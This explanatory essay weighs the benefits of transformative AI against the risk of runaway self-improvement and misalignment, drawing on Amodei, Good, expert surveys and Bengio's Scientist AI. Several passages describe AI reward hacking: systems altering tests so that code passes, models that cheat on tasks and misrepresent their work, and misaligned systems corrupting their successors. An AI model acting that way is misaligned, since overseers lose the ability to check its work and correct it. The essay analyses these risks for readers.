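# Weighing the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of runaway self-improvement and misalignment

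## What is being weighed against what?

Transformative AI is AI that can do most scientific and technical work at least as well as human experts, and so change the overall pace of progress. Today's systems can do parts of that work. People who expect AI to become able to do the rest see very large potential benefits (cures for most diseases, much longer lives, material abundance) and very large risks (human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future). An AI capable enough to bring about the benefits is probably also capable enough to cause the harms. The debate over whether to build such systems, and how fast, is largely about how to weigh the benefits against the risks.

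### The upside: decades of medicine in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an unusually detailed account of AI's potential benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. This definition is more demanding than the one of transformative AI above, but the two are close enough for his forecasts to be relevant.

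Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing or the mRNA vaccine, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent is what limits progress, a huge new supply from AI should speed it up. Amodei guesses at a factor of ten or more, which would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of getting a century's worth in a single year, because cells and animals develop at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

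His list of what this would achieve includes prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong. He also sells the technology, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. The whole list depends on the AI doing what people ask of it.

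### The downside: successors that nobody can correct

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. A "goal" can simply mean the result that a system's behaviour steadily tends towards, whether or not the system has wishes or feelings.

A company might train a system to write software by rewarding it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. The developers want programs that work, but the system gets the same reward if it alters the tests so that anything passes. Training can then produce a system that is very good at getting tests to pass but unreliable at writing software. Nobody intended to give it the wrong goal, which came from the gap between what the developers wanted and what they measured.

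On this scale, misalignment is a nuisance, because an engineer can notice the altered tests, work out what went wrong and retrain the system. An intelligence explosion could leave people unable to see such a fault, understand it or act on it.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, compressing years of progress into months or less. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, gave the classic statement of the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent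 machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out that condition.

Earlier, in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

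Good's argument leaves a step unstated. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the process has to repeat, with a first AI building a second, the second building a third, and each being better at AI research than the one before. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Ord uses the term broadly enough to include loops that give a modest speed-up or soon fizzle out. That breadth is sensible, because Good's definition guarantees only one better machine and doesn't establish how much harder the next improvement will be. "Unquestionably" was therefore too strong a word for his prediction of an intelligence explosion. His timing was also off, since he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

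The two ideas combine if a system that tampers with its tests is given the job of building its own successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults, and that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of the next one. Ord similarly argues that one unaligned AI could corrupt every AI that comes after it. The defect would then pass to successors that are each more capable than the last and harder for people to check. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues write, the loss of control could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They also worry that society would have too little time to adapt and that a state or company could escape all checks on its power. Both dangers would remain even if every system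 did exactly what its owner wanted.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He still calls it a real risk, because training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and developers cannot fully predict the result.

Parts of the self-improvement loop are already running in late 2026. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though the company says that humans remain central. How much this speeds up progress is harder to tell. The evaluation group METR examined the question from inside Anthropic,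 but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The best models still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

### Odds, stakes and choices

Comparing the two prospects requires at least rough numbers, and people often mix up what those numbers refer to.

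A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds transformative AI by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall chance of a catastrophe from AI built by then is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. So one person can say "5%", meaning the overall chance, and another "10%", meaning the conditional chance, without disagreeing. Someone who thinks transformative AI is only 10% likely by 2040, but catastrophe 50% likely if it comes, also arrives at 5% overall. If a laboratory then announced success, this person would put the risk at 50%, while someone with the original estimates would put it at 10%. The conditional figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to build transformative AI.

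Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an operation has a 90% chance of adding ten years to a patient's life and a 10% chance of killing the patient, who would otherwise have lived another forty years. Its expected value is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 40) = 5 years gained. If the risk of death were 20%, the expected value would be (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 40) = 0, even though the operation would still be four times as likely to succeed as to kill the patient. A high chance of success is therefore not enough to make something a good bet.

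In 1965, Good made a rough estimate of the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a thousandth of Keynes's value to build it. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the cost. But if the sign is negative, a one-in-a-billion chance of the bad outcome is an equally strong reason not to spend the money. With stakes this large, the machine's cost hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the machine would benefit or harm the world, which Good left open.

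It is easy to confuse three questions: how likely each outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and what anyone should do. The surgeon's 90% is an answer to the first, and better evidence could correct it. Weighing ten extra years against forty lost ones is an answer to the second, and a patient in constant pain might weigh them differently. The third is whether to consent, which depends on the other two answers, how the patient feels about risking their life, and the alternatives. A patient who learns that a safer technique will arrive next year may refuse today's operation even if its odds and the value they place on each outcome haven't changed.

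Two people can agree on the odds with AI and still disagree about whether to build it. Suppose Maria and Tom both think that building transformative AI now has a 90% chance of the upside and a 10% chance of extinction. Maria is thinking about the people alive today, and she wants to build it because most of them will otherwise die of the diseases and ageing that the upside would treat. Tom is thinking about everyone who might live in the centuries to come, and he finds a 10% risk far too high because none of them would exist after an extinction. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the odds.

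Suppose Tom then accepts Maria's view of whose lives count. They could still disagree about which options exist. Tom might think that five more years of safety research would halve the danger, while Maria might think that a rival would build the system first. Ord mentions options between building at full speed and never building, such as monthly limits on how far capabilities may rise and enforced pauses at set levels.

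Real disputes often mix these questions. Amodei thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good "if we act decisively and carefully", which is a conditional answer to the first question. His company's decision to keep building is an answer to the third, and it rests partly on his belief, already stated in 2024, that the basic development of the technology seems inevitable. A reader could accept his odds but reject the decision to build, or think the odds much worse and still agree that one company's abstaining would achieve little.

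Good himself later changed his mind. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In 1998, aged 82, he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony, and Barrat quotes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that we are lemmings and that international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

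## Should great benefit and great harm have similar probabilities?

Good wrote his sentences about survival and extinction 33 years apart, but in both he assumed that somebody would build the machine and that it would be enormously powerful. The similar-magnitude argument starts from the same assumption. If great benefit and great harm both depend on AI becoming very powerful, then anyone who takes one seriously should take the other seriously too, and should give them probabilities of roughly the same size.

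### The argument in numbers

Neither extreme can happen unless transformative AI arrives. (Ordinary AI will do some good and some damage, but the argument is about the extremes.) The probability of each is therefore a product of two numbers:

P(very good) = P(arrival) × P(very good, given arrival)

P(very bad) = P(arrival) × P(very bad, given arrival)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(arrival), so the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how likely each outcome is once transformative AI exists.

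The argument so far is arithmetic, and anyone who agrees that great benefit and great harm both require transformative AI has to accept it. The last step is a judgement that nobody has a strong reason to think one is much more likely than the other once transformative AI arrives, so their probabilities should be within about a factor of ten of each other.

Take a forecaster who thinks that, once transformative AI has arrived, a very good outcome has a probability of 0.7 and a very bad one 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for everything in between. Her overall probabilities depend on how likely she thinks arrival is:

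| Probability of arrival | Very good outcome | Very bad outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 7 to 1 |
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 7 to 1 |
| 50% | 35% | 5% | 7 to 1 |

If a run of disappointing results persuades her to lower the chance that powerful AI arrives from 50% to 10%, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 5% to 1%, and her estimate for the cures falls from 35% to 7%. Both fall by the same proportion because both outcomes depend on powerful AI arriving.

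People often discount only one of the two probabilities. A politician might promise that AI will cure cancer within fifteen years, then dismiss extinction as science fiction. In dismissing it, the politician doubts that AI will become powerful enough to cause extinction, but curing cancer would also require a powerful AI. The politician could still be right, because a very powerful AI might also be very safe, but that is a claim about how likely harm is once such an AI exists, and it needs a separate defence.

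In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes and rejects one such defence, which he attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. It holds that developers will train AI to do what people ask, so AI is no more likely to go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun with a probability of doom below 0.01%. He may be wrong about how safe AI is, but he isn't making the politician's mistake.

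Likewise, a pessimist who expects AI to outwit and destroy humanity can't also dismiss its promised medical benefits by arguing that it will never be clever enough to deliver them.

Two probabilities can differ widely and still be within a factor of ten of each other. Once advanced AI has arrived, the probabilities of a very good and a very bad outcome can't add up to more than 1, so a person who puts the very bad outcome at 10% can put the very good one at 90% at most, which is a ratio of 9 to 1 and within the limit. To exceed the limit on the hopeful side, someone has to put catastrophe below one in eleven, or about 9%. If they put it at 2%, any figure above 20% for the very good outcome exceeds the limit. The real dispute is therefore with people who have high hopes and think the risk is a few per cent or less, and with people who think catastrophe is nearly certain.

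### Dividing up the outcomes

The factor of ten relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be given equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works well for a die because the six faces are alike and everybody agrees that there are six, but there is no agreed list of the ways transformative AI could turn out.

One way to make such a list is to ask what a catastrophe would require. Perhaps four things have to go wrong: the AI acquires a goal that nobody intended, its developers fail to notice, it gets access to something it can use to do enormous damage, and nobody shuts it down in time. Each either happens or doesn't, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A person who knows nothing about these four events gives each combination a probability of 1/16. Only one combination contains all four failures, so if the other fifteen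 count as very good, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of the good outcome.

One could just as easily start by asking what a very good outcome would require. Perhaps four things have to go right: the AI does what its developers intend, no government or company uses it to seize permanent power, no terrorist uses it to build a weapon that kills nearly everyone, and the great powers don't go to war over it. Only one of the sixteen possible combinations contains all four successes. If the other fifteen count as very bad, the odds are now 15 to 1 against a very good outcome.

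Both lists are reasonable, and the person using them is equally ignorant with either one. Yet the answers differ by a factor of 225, and both fall outside the limit of ten, on opposite sides. Sorting everything into "good" and "bad" gives even odds only because someone chose to use two categories.

These lists also omit middling outcomes, which may account for most of the probability. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre expects the future to be more like the present, a compromise between many parties. He rejects a view popular on the forum LessWrong, that the future will be either almost worthless or almost perfect depending on whether people solve alignment in time. Lovre thinks weaker AI systems will probably have changed the world, and made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Alignment may be fairly easy, but people probably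 won't use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals. And humans may find it easier to trade with AIs than pessimists suppose.

If Lovre is right, both extremes have small probabilities, and the ratio between them depends heavily on where the forecaster draws the lines. A forecaster might give 0.8 to the middle, 0.15 to very good outcomes and 0.05 to very bad ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. She might then decide that a world which has cured most cancers, but where hardly anyone lives past 100, is good rather than very good. If such worlds account for 0.1 of the 0.15, the ratio drops to 1 to 1, even though her beliefs about what will happen haven't changed.

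A weaker version of the last step, that extreme odds need strong evidence, still holds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies a person's starting odds by the strength of the evidence. That strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if AI is going to turn out well than if it is going to turn out badly. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes evidence with a strength of 100, but someone who began with the first list, at 15 to 1, needs a strength of less than 7 to reach 100 to 1. So even this version depends on a person's starting odds. It is a strong objection to someone who claims odds of 10,000 to 1, but not much of one to someone who claims 20 to 1.

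### Jones, Nielsen and Amodei

Several prominent writers accept that the two extremes depend on the same thing. They are much vaguer about the ratio.

The Stanford economist Jones (2023) writes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI could raise living standards more than electricity or the internet did, and that it may pose greater risks than nuclear weapons. He adds that these possibilities, "however likely or unlikely", are correlated. He thinks AI is most likely to threaten human existence in the same world where it brings profound gains in living standards.

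Two probabilities can be correlated without being similar. Buying a lottery ticket raises the chance of winning both £10 and the jackpot, but the £10 prize remains far more likely. Jones claims only that the chances of great benefit and great harm from AI are correlated in this way. He doesn't estimate their relative size. For the danger in his model of acceptable risk, he tries 1% and 2% a year, and says he made up both figures.

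*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) explains more clearly why great benefit and great harm should go together. Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, thinks that deep understanding is always dual use, because it gives people more control over the world in general. Relativity and quantum mechanics were crucial to much of modern medicine and materials science, but they also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have learned only the pleasant consequences, and he expects the same of AI even if it remains purely a tool. There may be an easy recipe for ending humanity that people don't yet know enough to find, and a system that can find cures for diseases might be able to find that recipe too.

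This is a good reason to think that a very powerful AI would be *able* to do both, but it is much weaker evidence about which of them would happen. Every pharmacist, for example, knows enough to poison customers, but hardly any do.

Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom". He thinks it encourages fatalism, and says he kept hearing people at AI companies use it as though their own choices had no effect on the outcome. This is a problem for any argument about a single ratio, because the ratio depends on those choices. In a hypothetical example, careful development gives a very good outcome a probability of 0.8 and a very bad one 0.03, while a reckless race gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The ratio is about 27 to 1 in the first case and less than 2 to 1 in the second. A forecaster can average the two, but the average includes a guess about how people will behave, so anyone who can influence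 that behaviour should want to see the two cases separately.

Amodei wrote an essay about each side. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he says that most people underestimate both how radical the upside could be and how bad the risks could be. Many of the benefits look inevitable to him because of market forces, unless the risks derail everything, but he thinks people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. The essay describes a world in which "everything goes right", so the cures he describes depend on more than powerful AI arriving.

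Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the risks. It begins by repeating the earlier essay's definition of powerful AI almost word for word, including the summary "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The two essays therefore share a P(arrival), which Amodei thinks is high. He sees "a very strong chance" that such systems will come within the next few years. According to *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an Axios article about the essay, these machines could produce anything from words and videos to biological agents and weapons systems.

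He then asks the reader to imagine advising a government when 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world and work at ten times everyone else's speed. The adviser would worry about what the newcomers want, and whether terrorists or a dictator could use them. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world so fast that it became unstable. These are the same newcomers who might cure Alzheimer's disease in the first essay.

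Amodei doesn't think anyone needs a detailed story of how misalignment would happen. He argues that some of the strange behaviours AI systems develop will be persistent, some will be destructive, and the combination will become dangerous as the systems grow more capable. He concludes that the risk has a "measurable probability" but doesn't give a number. He also says that nothing in his discussion of the risks is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

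According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned a chance of doom of about 10–25% in interviews, and have carried on building AI. If those figures assume that powerful AI arrives, and every other outcome is very good, great benefit is between three and nine times as likely as doom. Any chance of a middling outcome lowers that ratio, so on their own figures it stays below ten. But people who give such numbers in interviews rarely define doom or say whether they assume that powerful AI arrives.

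Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also sees the essays as complementary, but thinks Amodei gets the odds wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticizes Amodei's response to the main pessimistic argument, that systems trained to pursue many different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out wrong. Häggström calls this a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He argues that if work in the lab has taught Amodei why the pessimists' prediction would fail, and fail in a way that is good for people, Amodei should explain what he learned.

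That demand seems fair. Messiness is a reason to be less sure of any prediction, including a hopeful one. It can justify lowering a 99% estimate of doom, but it can't by itself justify concluding that our odds are good. The two men hardly differ about how powerful the AI would be, so they disagree almost entirely about how likely things are to go well once it arrives.

### What researchers answer when asked for both

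Surveys can show whether informed people assign similar probabilities to great benefit and great harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the newest large survey with published answers for both extremes. The research group AI Impacts conducted it in October 2023, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* lists the results only as "coming soon".

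The participants had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% between five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. At one end was an extremely good outcome, such as people's lives quickly getting much better, and at the other an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The three options in between were "on balance good", roughly neutral and "on balance bad". Because they all had to assume that such machines will exist, their answers correspond to the 0.7 and the 0.1 in the worked example, before any multiplication.

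The 2,704 people who answered gave much lower probabilities than 0.7 and 0.1. The median was 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad, a ratio of 2 to 1. These low medians suggest that most of the probability went to the three options in between.

Many researchers, both optimists and pessimists, took the opposite extreme seriously. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among participants who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

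Older surveys used nearly the same five options. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent their questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. They set a lower bar for the machine, which only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019.

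| Survey | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (means) | 24% | 18% | 1.3 to 1 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 (medians) | 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (medians) | 20% | 2% | 10 to 1 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 (medians) | 10% | 5% | 2 to 1 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (medians) | 10% | 5% | 2 to 1 |

In every row, the probabilities of great benefit and great harm are within a factor of ten of each other, with 2019 right at that limit. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed the same. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome later fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

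The ratio of the two medians in the table can hide wide disagreement among respondents. For example, three respondents might give extremely good and extremely bad outcomes probabilities of 20% and 1%, 10% and 5%, and 2% and 20%. The medians would be 10% and 5%, as in 2023, but the first respondent would consider an extremely good outcome 20 times as likely as an extremely bad one, while the third would consider it a tenth as likely. Some real respondents had similarly lopsided views. In 2023, 64% gave both extremes a probability above zero, so more than a third gave at least one of them no chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019, 11% of respondents put all their probability on the two good options and none on neutral or worse, which it describes as a possible sign of overconfidence.

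The estimates also depend on who is surveyed, and they differed considerably among the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average probability of 28% to an extremely good outcome and 24% to an extremely bad one. Members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave 31% and 6%, though only a tenth of them replied. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and they gave 20% and 8%.

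The fourth group, from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, averaged 17%, 24%, 23%, 17% and 18% across the five options. These averages are close to the 20% that the principle of indifference assigns to each of five options. This may be a coincidence, since differing views can average out to a nearly even spread even when nobody in the group holds such a view. It might also mean that some respondents had no firm opinion and spread their probability across the options listed. In that case, a form with four good options and two bad ones would have produced a more optimistic average.

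Other results also suggest that wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The questions are similar, but the forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers also asked directly about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without telling participants, as the main question did, to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. Between 41% and 51% of participants, depending on the wording, gave this at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance in the main question. Dropping the assumption should have lowered the probability, unless weaker AI could also cause such an outcome.

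The surveys are decent evidence that many AI researchers take both great benefit and great harm seriously, but poor evidence for any exact ratio between their probabilities. Grace and colleagues note that their participants are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

The newest expert panel forecast the size of AI's effects without separating good from bad. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from April and May 2026 on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Their average forecast had risen by 0.2 levels in nine months. If greater impact also means a greater chance of transformative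 AI, they should now think both great benefit and great harm more likely than they did in 2025.

The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median forecast of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2022, an earlier group of 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues cite their median estimate of 0.38%.

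Together, the two figures imply that the chance of extinction after arrival is 0.38 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.5%. The chance of a very good outcome would have to be below 5% to stay within a factor of ten of that. Nobody on the 2026 panel estimated that chance, but 70% of its superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be at least somewhat positive. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered four years apart, and extinction leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Still, if superforecasters today hold a figure close to the 2022 one, doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive can't explain why it is so low. They must think that such an AI would almost certainly leave humanity alive.

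## Can the benefits come without runaway self-improvement?

The similar-magnitude argument assumes that great benefit and great harm both need transformative AI. That is plausible for a takeover by runaway machines, but less obvious for the benefits. A program that predicts how a molecule will bind to a protein can help cure a disease even if it can't do most scientific work and never improves itself. If enough programs like that together produce large benefits, the probabilities of great benefit and great harm don't have to rise and fall together.

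### What this does to the ratio

A forecaster might give a very good outcome a probability of 0.7 and a very bad one 0.1 if transformative AI arrives, and large benefits a probability of 0.3 if it never does. If she thinks arrival is 10% likely, her probability of benefit is (0.1 × 0.7) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.34, while her probability of catastrophe is still 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Probability of arrival | Benefit | Catastrophe | Ratio |
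|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.4% | 0.1% | 304 to 1 |
| 10% | 34% | 1% | 34 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 |
| 90% | 66% | 9% | about 7 to 1 |

The ratio was 7 to 1 in every row before she added the 0.3, but now it grows as transformative AI becomes less likely. Someone who doesn't believe an intelligence explosion will happen can therefore be optimistic about AI without contradiction. Even a politician who promises a cure for cancer and dismisses the risk of extinction may be consistent, if the politician expects the cure to come from ordinary AI. But the politician then has to defend the 0.3, which accounts for 27 of the 34 percentage points in the second row.

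The table also adds together benefits of different sizes. The 0.3 might stand for a few dozen good new drugs and somewhat faster economic growth, whereas the 0.7 stands for a world without most diseases. If the forecaster counts only the larger benefit, and ordinary AI can't produce it, she is back at 7 to 1.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known account of a future in which AI brings large benefits without runaway self-improvement. "Normal" is slightly misleading, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, though over decades.

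Their reason is that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use the product well are separate jobs, each with its own limits on speed. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. In medicine, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

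Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would change much. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them. For example, a hospital would still have to trust an AI before using it, however many times the AI had rewritten its own code. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. They thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it, but that judgment looks less certain now that parts of the self-improvement loop are already running.

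The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal. That is a fair objection to their views on safety, but it doesn't much affect the 0.3, which only requires that ordinary AI eventually does a lot of good.

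Some evidence suggests that the benefits can come without runaway self-improvement. AI's best-known scientific success so far, predicting how proteins fold, needed no system with goals of its own. Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, and they find more than the older methods did. The drug found with AI that is furthest along is probably rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring. In September 2026, the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before a company normally seeks approval. It called this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. Nobody knows yet whether the trial will succeed, and one drug is little evidence of how often such successes occur.

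Large benefits from ordinary AI aren't guaranteed either. Narayanan and Kapoor think that getting them will take difficult reforms, because AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't the bottleneck. They also say that competition can cancel out the gains in fields such as law and scientific research. If two opposing law firms each write twice as many documents, their clients may be no better off.

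### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who runs research at the nonprofit LawZero, wants to keep AI's scientific ability but remove its agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. A user gives it a statement, such as "this compound slows lung scarring", and it returns the probability that the statement is true.

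A system like this could still do research. It would work out how probable each competing theory is, given the data, and then propose the experiment most likely to tell the theories apart. Suppose one theory holds that a protein causes a disease, and another that the disease produces the protein. Both predict high levels of the protein in patients, so measuring it wouldn't help. The system would instead propose blocking the protein, because only the first theory predicts that patients will then recover. People would run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again.

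In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to keep the system from acquiring goals. They would present most of the training text as "someone claimed X" rather than "X", so that the system learns to explain human desires and errors rather than imitate them. They would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Developers currently train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, which can teach flattery or worse behavior.

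The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible predictors would do that, and the training does not favour them.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for relabelling the training text but give no finished method for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

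Customers want those larger systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio said his next step was to build an agent from the predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and choose on that basis. He believes a similar proof would apply. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions, so the design could easily arrive too late to matter.

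Scientist AI also breaks the link between benefit and harm at a different point than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does. Narrow versions, trained on one field of science, would add to the 0.3. But a version able to do most scientific work would itself be transformative AI, so its main effect would be to lower the 0.1. If it cut that figure to 0.02 and left the 0.7 unchanged, the ratio after arrival would be 35 to 1. But Scientist AI might not prevent an intelligence explosion. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed, among other uses, that it help people design superintelligent AI, arguing that a trustworthy assistant is safer for this than an agent that might deceive them.

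### How fast could even a superhuman AI cure diseases?

Many people who want to develop AI further think ordinary AI will never deliver the biggest benefits, and their usual example is ending ageing. Biologists have worked on it for decades and made little progress, and perhaps the problem is too hard for humans even with better software. Amodei's forecast of much longer lives also assumes powerful AI.

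*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite. Language models learned from billions of examples of writing, but no comparable data exists on human bodies, and the writer guesses that we have about 0.01% of what a cure for ageing would need. Feedback is also slow, since a drug's side effects may take decades to appear, whereas a person can tell in seconds whether a generated picture looks right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly see hard limits on how fast AI can learn from experiments on people, because societies won't and shouldn't let such experiments multiply freely.

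Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. An AI that does the laboratory work a hundred times faster would cut the total from twelve years to just over eight. AI has already found the drug rentosertib, but the lead investigator still expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. After approval, someone has to manufacture enough of the drug and get it to patients.

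But AI could still produce many more cures, even if each one took almost as long to test. If one drug candidate in ten currently passes its trials, and a superhuman AI picked candidates so well that five in ten passed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Companies could also run far more trials at once, if they could find the patients and the money. Decades of ordinary progress might therefore arrive in a single decade.

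Treatments for ageing are harder to test. If a company treats a group of sixty-year-olds in the hope that they will live to 150, it would take ninety years to prove directly that the treatment worked. A blood test that predicted lifespan would give an answer much sooner, but researchers would first have to show that the test was reliable in people who had taken the treatment.

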